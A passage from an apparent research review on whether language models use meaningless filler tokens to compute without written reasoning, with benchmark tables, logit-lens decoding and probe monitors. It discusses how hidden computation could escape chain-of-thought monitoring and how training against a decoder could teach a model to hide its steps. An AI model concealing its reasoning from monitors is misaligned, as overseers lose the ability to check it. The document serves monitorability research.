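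| No filler | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |

Most of the gain came with the first 30 numbers, and on arithmetic some of it disappeared when the count was very long. The content of the filler hardly mattered. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 50 per cent with repeated dots and 51 per cent with 300 words of lorem ipsum.

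The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. A reader wondered whether this explanation, rather than the filler, had improved the answers. Greenblatt then kept the explanation but left out the filler, and accuracy was 45.8 per cent, about the same as the no-filler baseline. With the filler but no explanation, it was 50.4 per cent. So the filler itself improved accuracy, at least for this model.

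Written reasoning helps far more than filler. With up to 12,000 tokens to reason in, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 per cent of the competition problems, so filler gave about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. Under a length penalty, a short stretch of filler could still help a model that would otherwise answer immediately. A count to 30 takes roughly 60 tokens. At the earlier calculation's rate of 0.0003 per token, the penalty would be 1.8 points and the gain 3.8. For a count to 300, the penalty would be about 18 points and the gain 6. Written reasoning would still score higher than the short count, after the penalty, if it averaged fewer than about 1,450 tokens. That seems achievable on problems this easy if the model is trained to be brief.

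### Repeating the question

Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of the count. With five copies, Opus 4.5 scored 51 per cent on the competition problems, the same as with filler. With ten copies, it scored 60 per cent on arithmetic. Repetition worked better than filler for several other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 25 to 33 per cent on arithmetic with repetition but only to 26 per cent with filler.

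A second copy of the question contains information, so a gain from repetition doesn't show that a model can use empty filler. This makes it harder to tell how far back the ability goes, because Greenblatt tested the oldest model that gained, Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, only with repetition. Its score rose from 19 to 22 per cent, a modest gain among many comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later, rose from 21 to 26 per cent, also with repetition. Greenblatt's clearest gains from filler are in models released in 2025.

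To compare models of different ability, Greenblatt estimated how long the problems would take a strong high-school competitor. Once a model passes some threshold of ability, repetition seems to increase the length of problem it can handle by a roughly constant 30 per cent. The benefit of filler grows more gradually with ability and levels off at about the same point.

Filler produced no significant gain on either set of problems for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Anthropic's small Haiku models or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2 gained 2 points on the competition problems, which was barely significant. Greenblatt made 34 of these comparisons, so one or two would appear significant by chance alone.

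Filler raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the competition problems from 46 to 53 per cent but cut its score on arithmetic from 53 to 32. Repeating the problem raised the arithmetic score to 68. The drop with filler may come from how the model was tested. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its response to discourage reasoning. In a later experiment, he counted any response with reasoning as wrong and reported that some amounts of filler made such responses much more common. If the same thing happened here, the score could have fallen even if the model was no worse at arithmetic.

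### Facts that depend on other facts

That later experiment, which Greenblatt published in January 2026 as *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions that link several facts. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state whose rank in order of joining the union equals selenium's atomic number. The model has to find the number, then the state, then the motto.

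A count to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17 to 31 per cent on two-hop questions but only from 5 to 7 per cent on three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered about 97 per cent of all the questions correctly.

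Filler greatly improved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on one question from outside the dataset. The researcher Leo Gao proposed the question in January 2023 to test whether future models could combine facts without a chain of thought. It asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 20 per cent of the time without filler and 80 per cent with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

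The Gemini results could be wrong, because the service that relayed the requests might sometimes have left out reasoning that the model had produced. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 per cent. Responses were limited to 20 tokens, and raising the limit made little difference. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions are also evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that used it should have answered many of them correctly.

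### Thirteen models, seventeen kinds of filler

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues published a broader test on 13 models. The tasks included arithmetic like Greenblatt's and multiplying two four-digit numbers. To compare models, they placed a count to 100, about 200 tokens, before each answer. The table shows the ten models they could prevent from reasoning by writing the start of the response.

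| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
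| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Opus 4.5's arithmetic result almost exactly reproduces Greenblatt's. Baherwani and colleagues report margins of error about the size of one standard error for 1,000 problems, so many of the 2- or 3-point changes could be due to chance.

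All three closed models gained on arithmetic. None of the seven open-weight models clearly did, though several gained on multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler helps only if a model already has some ability at the task. That fits the models that started near 10 per cent, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek V3.2, which started with a higher arithmetic score than Sonnet 4.5 and gained nothing.

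Greenblatt had found that the content of the filler made little difference to Opus 4.5, and Baherwani and colleagues broadly agree. They tried 17 kinds, including animal names, prime numbers and random tokens. Almost all helped Opus 4.5, and none hurt it. The kind of filler mattered much more for Qwen3-235B. Random numbers lowered its multiplication score when the prompt contained no solved examples and raised it when there were ten. All 17 kinds helped it on a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code. Greenblatt had tested only counting as filler on Qwen3-235B, which may be why no gain appeared.

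Some filler disrupted a model's behaviour. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it scored about 91 per cent on multiplication with ten examples and no filler. Digits of the Fibonacci sequence raised that score slightly, but lists of animals or fruits reduced it to nearly zero, and the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. Such a drop is weak evidence about whether filler supplies useful computation.

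### When the model reasons anyway

Outside researchers can't write the start of a response for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, so the researchers could only ask these models not to reason, and they discarded any response that contained reasoning. On arithmetic, Opus 4.6's score appeared to rise from 62 to 92 per cent with filler, the largest gain in the comparison, but discarding responses could explain much of it.

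Suppose a model that answers immediately gets 90 per cent of easy problems right and 20 per cent of hard ones, and a test has 500 of each. Its true accuracy is 55 per cent. If it reasons in writing on most problems, especially the hard ones, and those responses are excluded, the rest might cover 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones. It would get 83 of those 100 right without being any better at answering immediately.

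Opus 4.6 reasoned in about 90 per cent of its responses when the researchers asked it to write a count before answering, so its high score rests on roughly a tenth of the problems. Opus 4.5's results show how much this can affect a score. When it was free to reason, it did so in 61 per cent of responses and scored 67 per cent on the rest, but it scored only 57 or 58 per cent when the researchers prevented reasoning.

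These slips also show that both models, when given room to write meaningless numbers, usually wrote out their working instead. GPT-5.5 presents a different difficulty because it scored 99.8 per cent on arithmetic without filler. Even if that figure is accurate, the arithmetic problems can no longer be used to test whether filler helps it.

### A second task that leaves no trace

Baherwani and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 a rule, hidden from the user, to write "N/A" instead of the answer if the product of the two numbers was odd. The model followed the rule for 33.5 per cent of the odd products without filler and 44.5 per cent with a count to 100 as filler. Its accuracy on the remaining multiplications did not fall. Whether a product is odd depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the model could check this alongside the multiplication. Filler made no significant difference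 on two harder rules about remainders.

Qwen3-235B went from 0 to 98.8 per cent on the rule about odd products, but its multiplication became much worse. The score counts only problems where "N/A" is the right response, so a model could also raise it by writing "N/A" too often. The result for Opus 4.5 is smaller but more convincing. It shows that filler can support a decision that affects the output without any of the work appearing in the text. It isn't evidence of a secret aim, because the model was following an instruction.

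### Larger gains in two open models

Brauer and colleagues found much larger gains in open-weight models than one would expect from the arithmetic tests. They chose tasks with clear intermediate results and compared the models' immediate answers with their answers after filler made of dots, counts or the alphabet. The table gives the best-known amounts of filler for each task.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
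|---|---:|---:|
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |
| Adding two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter from a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |

Filler also raised DeepSeek V3's score from 54 to about 72 per cent on a task that required adding a given number to one recalled fact. On that task, scrambled counts and alphabets helped about 10 points less than ordered ones. The researchers conclude that the filler has to be easy for the model to process, whatever its content.

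Filler produced only a small average gain on adding two facts, but it changed more individual answers than that average suggests. With a count as filler, DeepSeek V3 corrected 135 of its answers to the 1,500 questions but got others wrong that it had previously got right. Because filler can improve some answers while disrupting others, an average gain near zero doesn't prove that a model makes no use of it.

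Filler can help the same family of models much more on one task than on another. Greenblatt had found no significant gain for DeepSeek V3 on generated arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues saw its score on equations nearly double. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, benefited little, improving from 43 to 47 per cent on the letter task and not at all on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in writing, produce its own filler. In the 71 per cent of attempts where it followed the instruction, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 per cent to 39 per cent when it wrote 25 dots and to 46 per cent when it counted to 25. Leaving out the other attempts could have affected the result, but filler supplied by the researchers raised the same model's score by a similar amount, from 31 to 46 per cent. Baherwani and colleagues also found that Opus 4.5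 did about as well when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly as when they supplied it.

Both models had examples and an instruction to follow, which is a long way from discovering filler during training with a length penalty.

### How much models can do without writing

Filler is only one influence on what a model can do without visible reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026) measured how well models answer without written reasoning, but not the effect of filler. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and tool use.

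They measured each model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of question it answers correctly half the time. A question's length is their estimate of how long a person would need to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They found the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's success rate as the questions got longer. GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 167 to 691 days.

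Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times. Some benchmarks had measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others, but they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. As a check, they also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. The results may be inflated by facts the models memorised and lowered by the unfamiliar demand for an immediate answer.

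Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test or whether to follow an instruction, but they doubt it is enough for complex long-term planning. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

GPT-6 Astra passed the first of those figures in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra answers nearly everything in the test suite. The UK AI Security Institute estimated about 30 minutes on maths alone. The trend predicted one doubling that year, but an increase from three minutes to between 15 and 40 is between two and four doublings.

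Astra improved most on tasks that need serial steps, where filler should help least. In an informal test of 24 prompts that September, Subramani found that Astra could often answer questions with four or five hops, compared with two or three for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asked Astra to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra always got this right. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent when the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming it, and to 20 per cent when Astra also had to identify the river from Einstein's birthplace.

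Subramani suspects that Astra's rumoured looped architecture explains the improvement, because each loop would give the model another chance to retrieve facts it needs. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani also points out that Astra fails questions that someone who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so a half-hour horizon in maths doesn't extend to every kind of reasoning.

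### Do the gains fit the theory?

In theory, filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds almost no sequential steps. Multiplication and adding several recalled facts both suit this. Multiplying two four-digit numbers, for example, takes 16 products of single digits, which a model can compute at the same time before adding them up. Greenblatt found that models were better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same length, though by less than expected.

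The generated arithmetic fits less obviously. In one of Greenblatt's examples, the model has to work out (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. The innermost product is −805. Dividing by 30 gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, and subtracting −1,901 from it gives 2,034. Five of the six operations form a single chain, and only the first bracket can be worked out separately.

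Filler can help with such a chain if the chain is short enough to fit within the model's layers. Multiplying −35 by 23 is a small parallel task. A model that answers immediately has to do it while keeping track of the brackets and holding the other numbers, all in very few residual streams. The extra positions could make each step more reliable, but they wouldn't allow more steps. Greenblatt also notes that filler can help with very serial problems.

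The chained facts give a rough way to separate the model's reliability on each hop from the number of hops it can complete. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18 to 34 per cent. If each hop succeeded independently, the success rate per hop rose from about 56 to 70 per cent, and the model should have answered about 24 per cent of four-hop questions with filler. Its accuracy on those stayed near chance. A fixed limit on the number of hops would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the hops are not really independent and some facts are harder than others.

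The number of hops a model can complete without writing out intermediate results depends on how much work each hop takes. When Greenblatt put tables of every possible answer in the prompt, so that the model could look up each fact instead of recalling it, Opus 4.5 solved three-hop problems perfectly and four-hop problems more than 75 per cent of the time. It still wrote no intermediate results, but it needed the problem and tables to be repeated.

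The theory is much less useful for predicting the size of a gain. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the system of equations and 3 on adding two facts. A simple reading of the theory would suggest a larger gain on the addition, because it starts with two independent lookups, while the equations require a chain of four calculations, each of which needs the previous result.

Some of the gain may not come from work on the question. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, and the model still gained on multiplication. That gain must have come from something else, such as a change in how the answer position distributed its attention. But Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results at the filler positions in their two models, so the reason filler helps may vary by model or even by task.

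## 2026: What happens inside the model at the empty tokens, and whether it can be read

Several large models answer more accurately after filler, but their scores don't show what they compute while processing it. Researchers have to examine the residual streams and the stored keys and values, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models. In July 2026, Brauer and colleagues published such measurements for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and Baherwani and colleagues published them for Qwen3-235B.

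### From the question to the filler to the answer

Many of Brauer and colleagues' measurements use questions that require the model to recall two numbers and add them, such as 74 and 6 in the question about tungsten and carbon.

They first measured how the answer position divided its attention among the parts of the prompt, using simpler questions that add a given number to one recalled fact. Without filler, the share going to the question in DeepSeek V3 peaked at 15.8 per cent, at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4 per cent, while the filler received 13 per cent with 10 dots and 18 per cent with 100. In both cases, most of the rest went to the instructions and solved examples.

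The filler dots attended to the question in the middle layers, and later dots attended to earlier ones, so information about the question could reach the answer through the dots. Attention weights alone don't show what information passed along this route or whether the answer depended on it.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens gives a view of the content. Normally, only the vector at the top of the stack passes through the unembedding, the matrix that turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a lower layer:

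probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, norm rescales it, *W* is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the result as the token the model would predict if it decoded its output from that layer. The method can work because every layer adds to the same running sum, so a middle layer's vector is often similar enough in form to the last layer's for *W* to decode it.

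Brauer and colleagues ignored all tokens except numbers and counted how often the top number exactly matched one of the two facts or their sum. With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 questions correctly. The table gives the position and layer where each value was easiest to read in those 244.

| Value | Position | Layer | Exact match |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First fact | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
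| Second fact | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The label comes after the question and is the same in every prompt, so it works as one more filler token. The first fact is easiest to read at the label and the first few dots, and the second is easiest to read later in the row. Without filler, both facts are only weakly readable and don't appear at separate positions.

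The high figure for the sum is unsurprising because a model about to output 80 should represent 80 just below its top layer. The readings for the two facts are more informative because the model never outputs either number.

When the model answered wrongly, the facts still appeared at the filler positions, but the correct sum almost never did. Pooling all the filler positions, the researchers found the sum among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers in 22 per cent of correct answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Both facts were among the top two in 34 per cent of correct answers and 55 per cent of wrong ones, probably because the sum no longer took one of the two places. This suggests that the model usually went wrong in the addition. On questions about the letters in a capital's name, the city was harder to find in wrong answers, so some of those errors began with a failure to recall the city.

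The researchers ran compressed versions of both models, with most parameters stored in four bits. A higher-precision version of DeepSeek V3 gave nearly the same readings. So did the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which accounts for how a change at one layer typically affects later layers. This lens picked out the same positions and layers for all three values, with accuracies within 2 points.

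### Moving one question's dots into another

A number can be readable at a dot without affecting the answer. To test whether the model used what it had computed there, Brauer and colleagues transplanted keys and values between questions. Suppose the target question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 40, which is 75, and the donor question asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 40, which is 54. The researchers run DeepSeek V3 on both questions. They then leave the target question in place, but replace its stored keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's in every layer, and let the model finish its answer. If the dots carry the recalled fact, 54 should become more likely.

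They ranked the donor's answer among all the tokens the model could output next, with 1 being the most likely.

| Type of question | Pairs | Dots | Donor answer's rank | Model gives donor's answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One fact plus a given number | 500 | 100 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| Two facts, with the first changed | 405 | 50 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
| System of equations | 409 | 100 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |

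The model rarely switched completely to the donor's answer. One likely reason is that the answer position could still attend to the target question, which had a different answer. On the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 35 per cent of pairs, but usually not to the donor's. Those changes are weak evidence because almost any foreign material in the cache might disrupt a calculation. The large rise of the donor's answer in particular is much stronger evidence.

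The researchers also used the two-fact questions to check the logit lens. They transplanted only the 12 filler positions where the lens had found the first fact in more than 15 per cent of examples. This moved the donor's answer up 65 places, compared with 70 when they transplanted all 53 filler positions. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up only 12 places and never made the model switch to it. In a similar test on the second fact, transplanting 16 positions produced 85 per cent of the full effect. So the positions where the lens finds a fact are largely the ones through which that fact affects the answer.

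### One ordinary pass, spread out

Solving the systems of equations takes a chain of calculations, so they can be used to compare filler with written reasoning. In one problem, *bec* = 50, *cad* = 2 × *bec* − 21, and the task is to find 2 × *cad* − 29. The successive values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. The prompt also defines variables that aren't needed.

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to 500 such problems in each of three conditions. When DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, the values appeared at the answer position, early values in lower layers and later values in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values followed the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

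The computation at the dots therefore seems to be an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions, rather than a written derivation with the words removed. This fits the theory that filler adds width but almost no depth. But the evidence is a visual comparison of averages on a single task, and the researchers don't claim that the two conditions use different algorithms.

### Recovering the hidden values without an answer key

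To measure how often the lens found 74 or 6, the researchers had to know which numbers to look for. An auditor usually wouldn't, so Brauer and colleagues developed a method that works from the model's internal states without labels or further training:

1. Save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers, 30 to 60. From each token's probability, subtract its average at the same layer and position across all the examples. This removes tokens that appear for every question, such as formatting. Keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each point.
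3. Add up each token's scores across all the layers and filler positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give the list to a second language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or concept the first model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

One list includes the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "uranium". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93, so a judge can work out that the model was probably adding 5 and 93.

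The next table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the method recovered the hidden value. When a question had two hidden facts, the method had to recover both. In the "no judge" column, the method succeeded if the value was among the top two numbers or, for names, the top two words. A judge also had two guesses. Haiku and Sonnet are Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
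|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| A letter from a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| A letter from a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

To test whether the judge was guessing likely answers from the type of task, the researchers gave it the list from a different question, and its accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. When they removed everything except numbers from the two-fact lists, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82 to 36 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 90 to 73 per cent for Kimi K2, about the same as with no judge. The element names had evidently helped it choose the right numbers.

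In a further control, they kept the names but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Sonnet still found both correct numbers in 39 per cent of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28 per cent for Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among numbers already in the list, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the correct numbers weren't in these lists. Sonnet presumably worked them out from the element names using its own knowledge of chemistry. This is still a legitimate way to decode the model's internal states, because the names came from them, but it would be less useful for a subject the judge doesn't know. On the equations, which have made-up variable names and random numbers, the judge added almost nothing.

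When the method missed, it usually picked another value from the same problem. On the equations, the target was the middle variable (79 in the example above), and the method ranked it first in 55 per cent of cases. In two thirds of the other cases, the top number was the next step of the calculation (158 in the example), and only 5 per cent had a number unrelated to the problem. An auditor would often get the right numbers without knowing what each one stood for.

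Samuel Marks, a member of the same team, had already used the logit lens on encoded reasoning in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025). He and Fang trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. With the lens, they could recover much of the reasoning, most accurately from the intermediate-to-late layers. Unlike the dots, the ROT-13 text itself contained a full chain of thought.

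The hidden numbers in Bharadwaj's small transformer might have been readable only because its training had put written steps in the same places as the dots. The results from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 suggest otherwise, because those models had no known training of that kind. Kimi K2.5, which did learn to reason in writing through reinforcement learning, had similar internal patterns when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning. Without a judge, the two facts were its top two numbers in 81 per cent of correct answers.

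### Where two kinds of filler diverge

Some of the gain from filler in Qwen3-235B has a different source. Baherwani and colleagues studied it mainly on the variable-counting task, where a list of animals helped the model much more than a list of Fibonacci numbers. They looked for the layers where this difference arises.

The researchers ran the model with Fibonacci filler but, at one layer, replaced the residual streams at all the filler positions with those from a run with animal names. If accuracy rose to the level reached with animal names, the replacement had recovered 100 per cent of the accuracy gap between the two fillers.

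| Layer replaced | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap recovered | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Replacing a single position had no meaningful effect, so the benefit is spread across the filler. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. The result at layer 0 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the vectors there hold little more than the identity of each token. Replacing them is almost the same as giving the model animal names in the first place, and the later layers can then process those names as usual.

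The decline after layer 30 is more informative because a replacement at layer 50 can affect only what the model reads from the filler at layer 50 or above. Replacements up to layer 30 recover the whole gap and those at layer 70 or above recover none, so the model probably reads most of what it needs from the filler between those layers.

The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the average residual stream across the filler. At layer 0, the probes did no better than the 20 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. At layer 75, they reached 70 per cent with animal names, 55 per cent with Fibonacci numbers and 56 per cent with no filler. The model's internal states therefore contained more information about the answer with animal names, the more helpful filler. However, a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and these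 tests had no equivalent of the transplants between questions.

The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animal names alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Order shouldn't matter this much if each token only provided more room for computation. The opening tokens may partly determine how the model treats what follows.

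### A gain without access to the question

The clearest evidence that filler can help without any hidden reasoning comes from multiplication. In a test with no solved examples, Baherwani and colleagues found that using a count as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. In another set of runs, accuracy rose from 41.8 per cent to 47.2 per cent with ordinary filler and to 48.8 per cent with blocked filler.

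This block prevents the filler positions from holding any partial result of the multiplication, so the gain has to come from a side effect of the added tokens, such as a shift in positions or attention.

The researchers also blocked other connections, such as those from the filler to the solved examples or between filler tokens. None of these blocks changed accuracy by more than 3 points. Repeated runs with nothing blocked differed by about as much, so these smaller effects don't identify any one route.

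Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, had already proposed a mechanism that needs no computation on the question. They put a string of slashes or other symbols between the instructions and the question, where the symbols can't draw on the question. Unlike in the no-CoT experiments, the models could then write out their reasoning. The string raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 72.3 to 74.6 per cent, and the researchers found gains in five other models.

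They trace the effect to the first layer. Each symbol receives a little attention, which reduces the share left for the real words. Because the symbols are identical, their values all push the result in nearly the same direction:

new attention output = λ × old attention output + a nearly constant shift

Here λ is slightly below 1. After this change, fewer of the numbers inside the first feed-forward network are close to zero. Shi and colleagues suggest that this strengthens the internal signals for digits and operators, which are often weak.

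To test the explanation, the researchers removed the symbols and directly pushed near-zero numbers in that network away from zero. In one comparison on MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 72.4 to 73.4 per cent, while the symbols raised it to 75.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the direct change did slightly better than the symbols. These results support the explanation, but the gains are small, and the researchers picked the best string length or settings from several, which tends to inflate gains.

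This mechanism can't explain much of the gain in the strongest models. Baherwani and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with repetitions of the word "pause". Its accuracy on multiplication rose from 71.8 to 80.7 per cent when the repetitions came after the question, but only to 73.4 per cent when they came before it. On arithmetic, the repetitions helped after the question and slightly hurt before it. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, symbols worked best before the question, and symbols at the end reduced accuracy to zero because the model kept repeating them. The two kinds of gain probably have different causes.

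So filler may help Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 mainly through work on the question, and Qwen3-235B partly through shifts in attention or position. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributes. The transplants show that DeepSeek V3 uses information stored at the dots, but without the dots it might have used the same information at the answer position. Blocking the dots' access to the question would help to settle this, because any of DeepSeek V3's large gain on the equations that remained would not come from reasoning about the question at the dots.

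### Internal states as a replacement for text

A monitor with access to the model's internal states might recover some of the reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out when it uses filler tokens. That would let a developer check its own models. Outside researchers can't do the same with Claude, Gemini or GPT, because the companies don't release the models' internal states.

It would also take a lot of computation. In DeepSeek V3, each reading through the logit lens multiplies a vector of 7,168 numbers by a matrix with a row for each of about 129,000 tokens, which takes roughly 0.9 billion multiplications. The decoding method does this at 31 layers, or about 29 billion multiplications per filler token. Running the model takes roughly 37 billion per token. A developer could decode occasional suspicious passages this way, but decoding every token would nearly double the computation.

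The test conditions also helped the decoder. Subtracting the average requires many prompts with the same layout, which the mixed traffic of a deployed model wouldn't supply. Without this step, Sonnet still recovered both facts in 74 per cent of one set of examples, compared with 82 per cent with it. The judge was also told that the tokens came from a calculation and to look for two numbers. A monitor reading unfamiliar text wouldn't be told whether the filler contained any reasoning.

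The largest gap is in the kind of reasoning tested. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with short intermediate values, such as a number or a city, so that they could check the decoder's answers. An intention to deceive someone isn't a single token. They think a capable judge might infer such an intention from related words in the list, but they haven't tested this. The lens also can't detect anything the model represents in directions the unembedding ignores, or computation in the attention patterns.

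A probe trained for one specific behaviour might do better, since it doesn't need the model's internal state to resemble a word. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this on small models that reason in vectors instead of written tokens. Some prompts included a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, and each monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it ranked a case where the hint had changed the answer above one where it hadn't, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

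On maths problems, probes worked almost as well on the models that reasoned in vectors (scoring about 0.90) as on a model that wrote out its steps (0.91). Turning the vectors into words with the logit lens also worked fairly well on maths, but it mostly produced unreadable fragments on general-knowledge questions.

The probes were less reliable on new material. For one model, the score fell from about 0.78 on the general-knowledge questions used in training to 0.53 on another set. Ferreira and colleagues were able to train their probes because they could run each question with and without the hint and see whether the answer changed. A developer looking for a secret plan may have no such examples to train on. The researchers also used models with only a billion parameters that they had trained to rely on hints.

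None of the models in these tests had an incentive to hide their internal states. A length penalty alone wouldn't create one, because it depends only on the number of tokens. If a model learned to use filler under such a penalty, its intermediate results might well stay readable. That could change if a developer also used the decoder's findings in training, because the model could then get more reward by representing the same steps in a form the decoder misses.

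## 2026: What training has produced so far, with filler and with length penalties

Some large models perform better with filler despite no known training in using it. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen this ability in Qwen3-235B, first with reinforcement learning and then by training it to imitate a stronger model. Neither method made it better at using filler. When other researchers trained smaller models to reason briefly, the reasoning became much shorter and sometimes less informative, but no published study appears to show it turning into filler.

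### Rewarding the answers that follow filler

In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B had to multiply two four-digit numbers. The prompt contained ten solved examples, each using one of the 17 types of filler the researchers had tested earlier, picked at random. The model could write a limited amount of filler before its answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, regardless of length.

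The prompt also allowed the model to reason "in an encoded manner" through its choice and ordering of the filler, so a gain would not have proved that empty tokens help.

The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the optimiser compared each attempt with the average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ average reward

A correct attempt changes the model far more when correct attempts are rare. Its advantage is 31 if it is the only correct one out of 32, but only 1 if half of them are correct.

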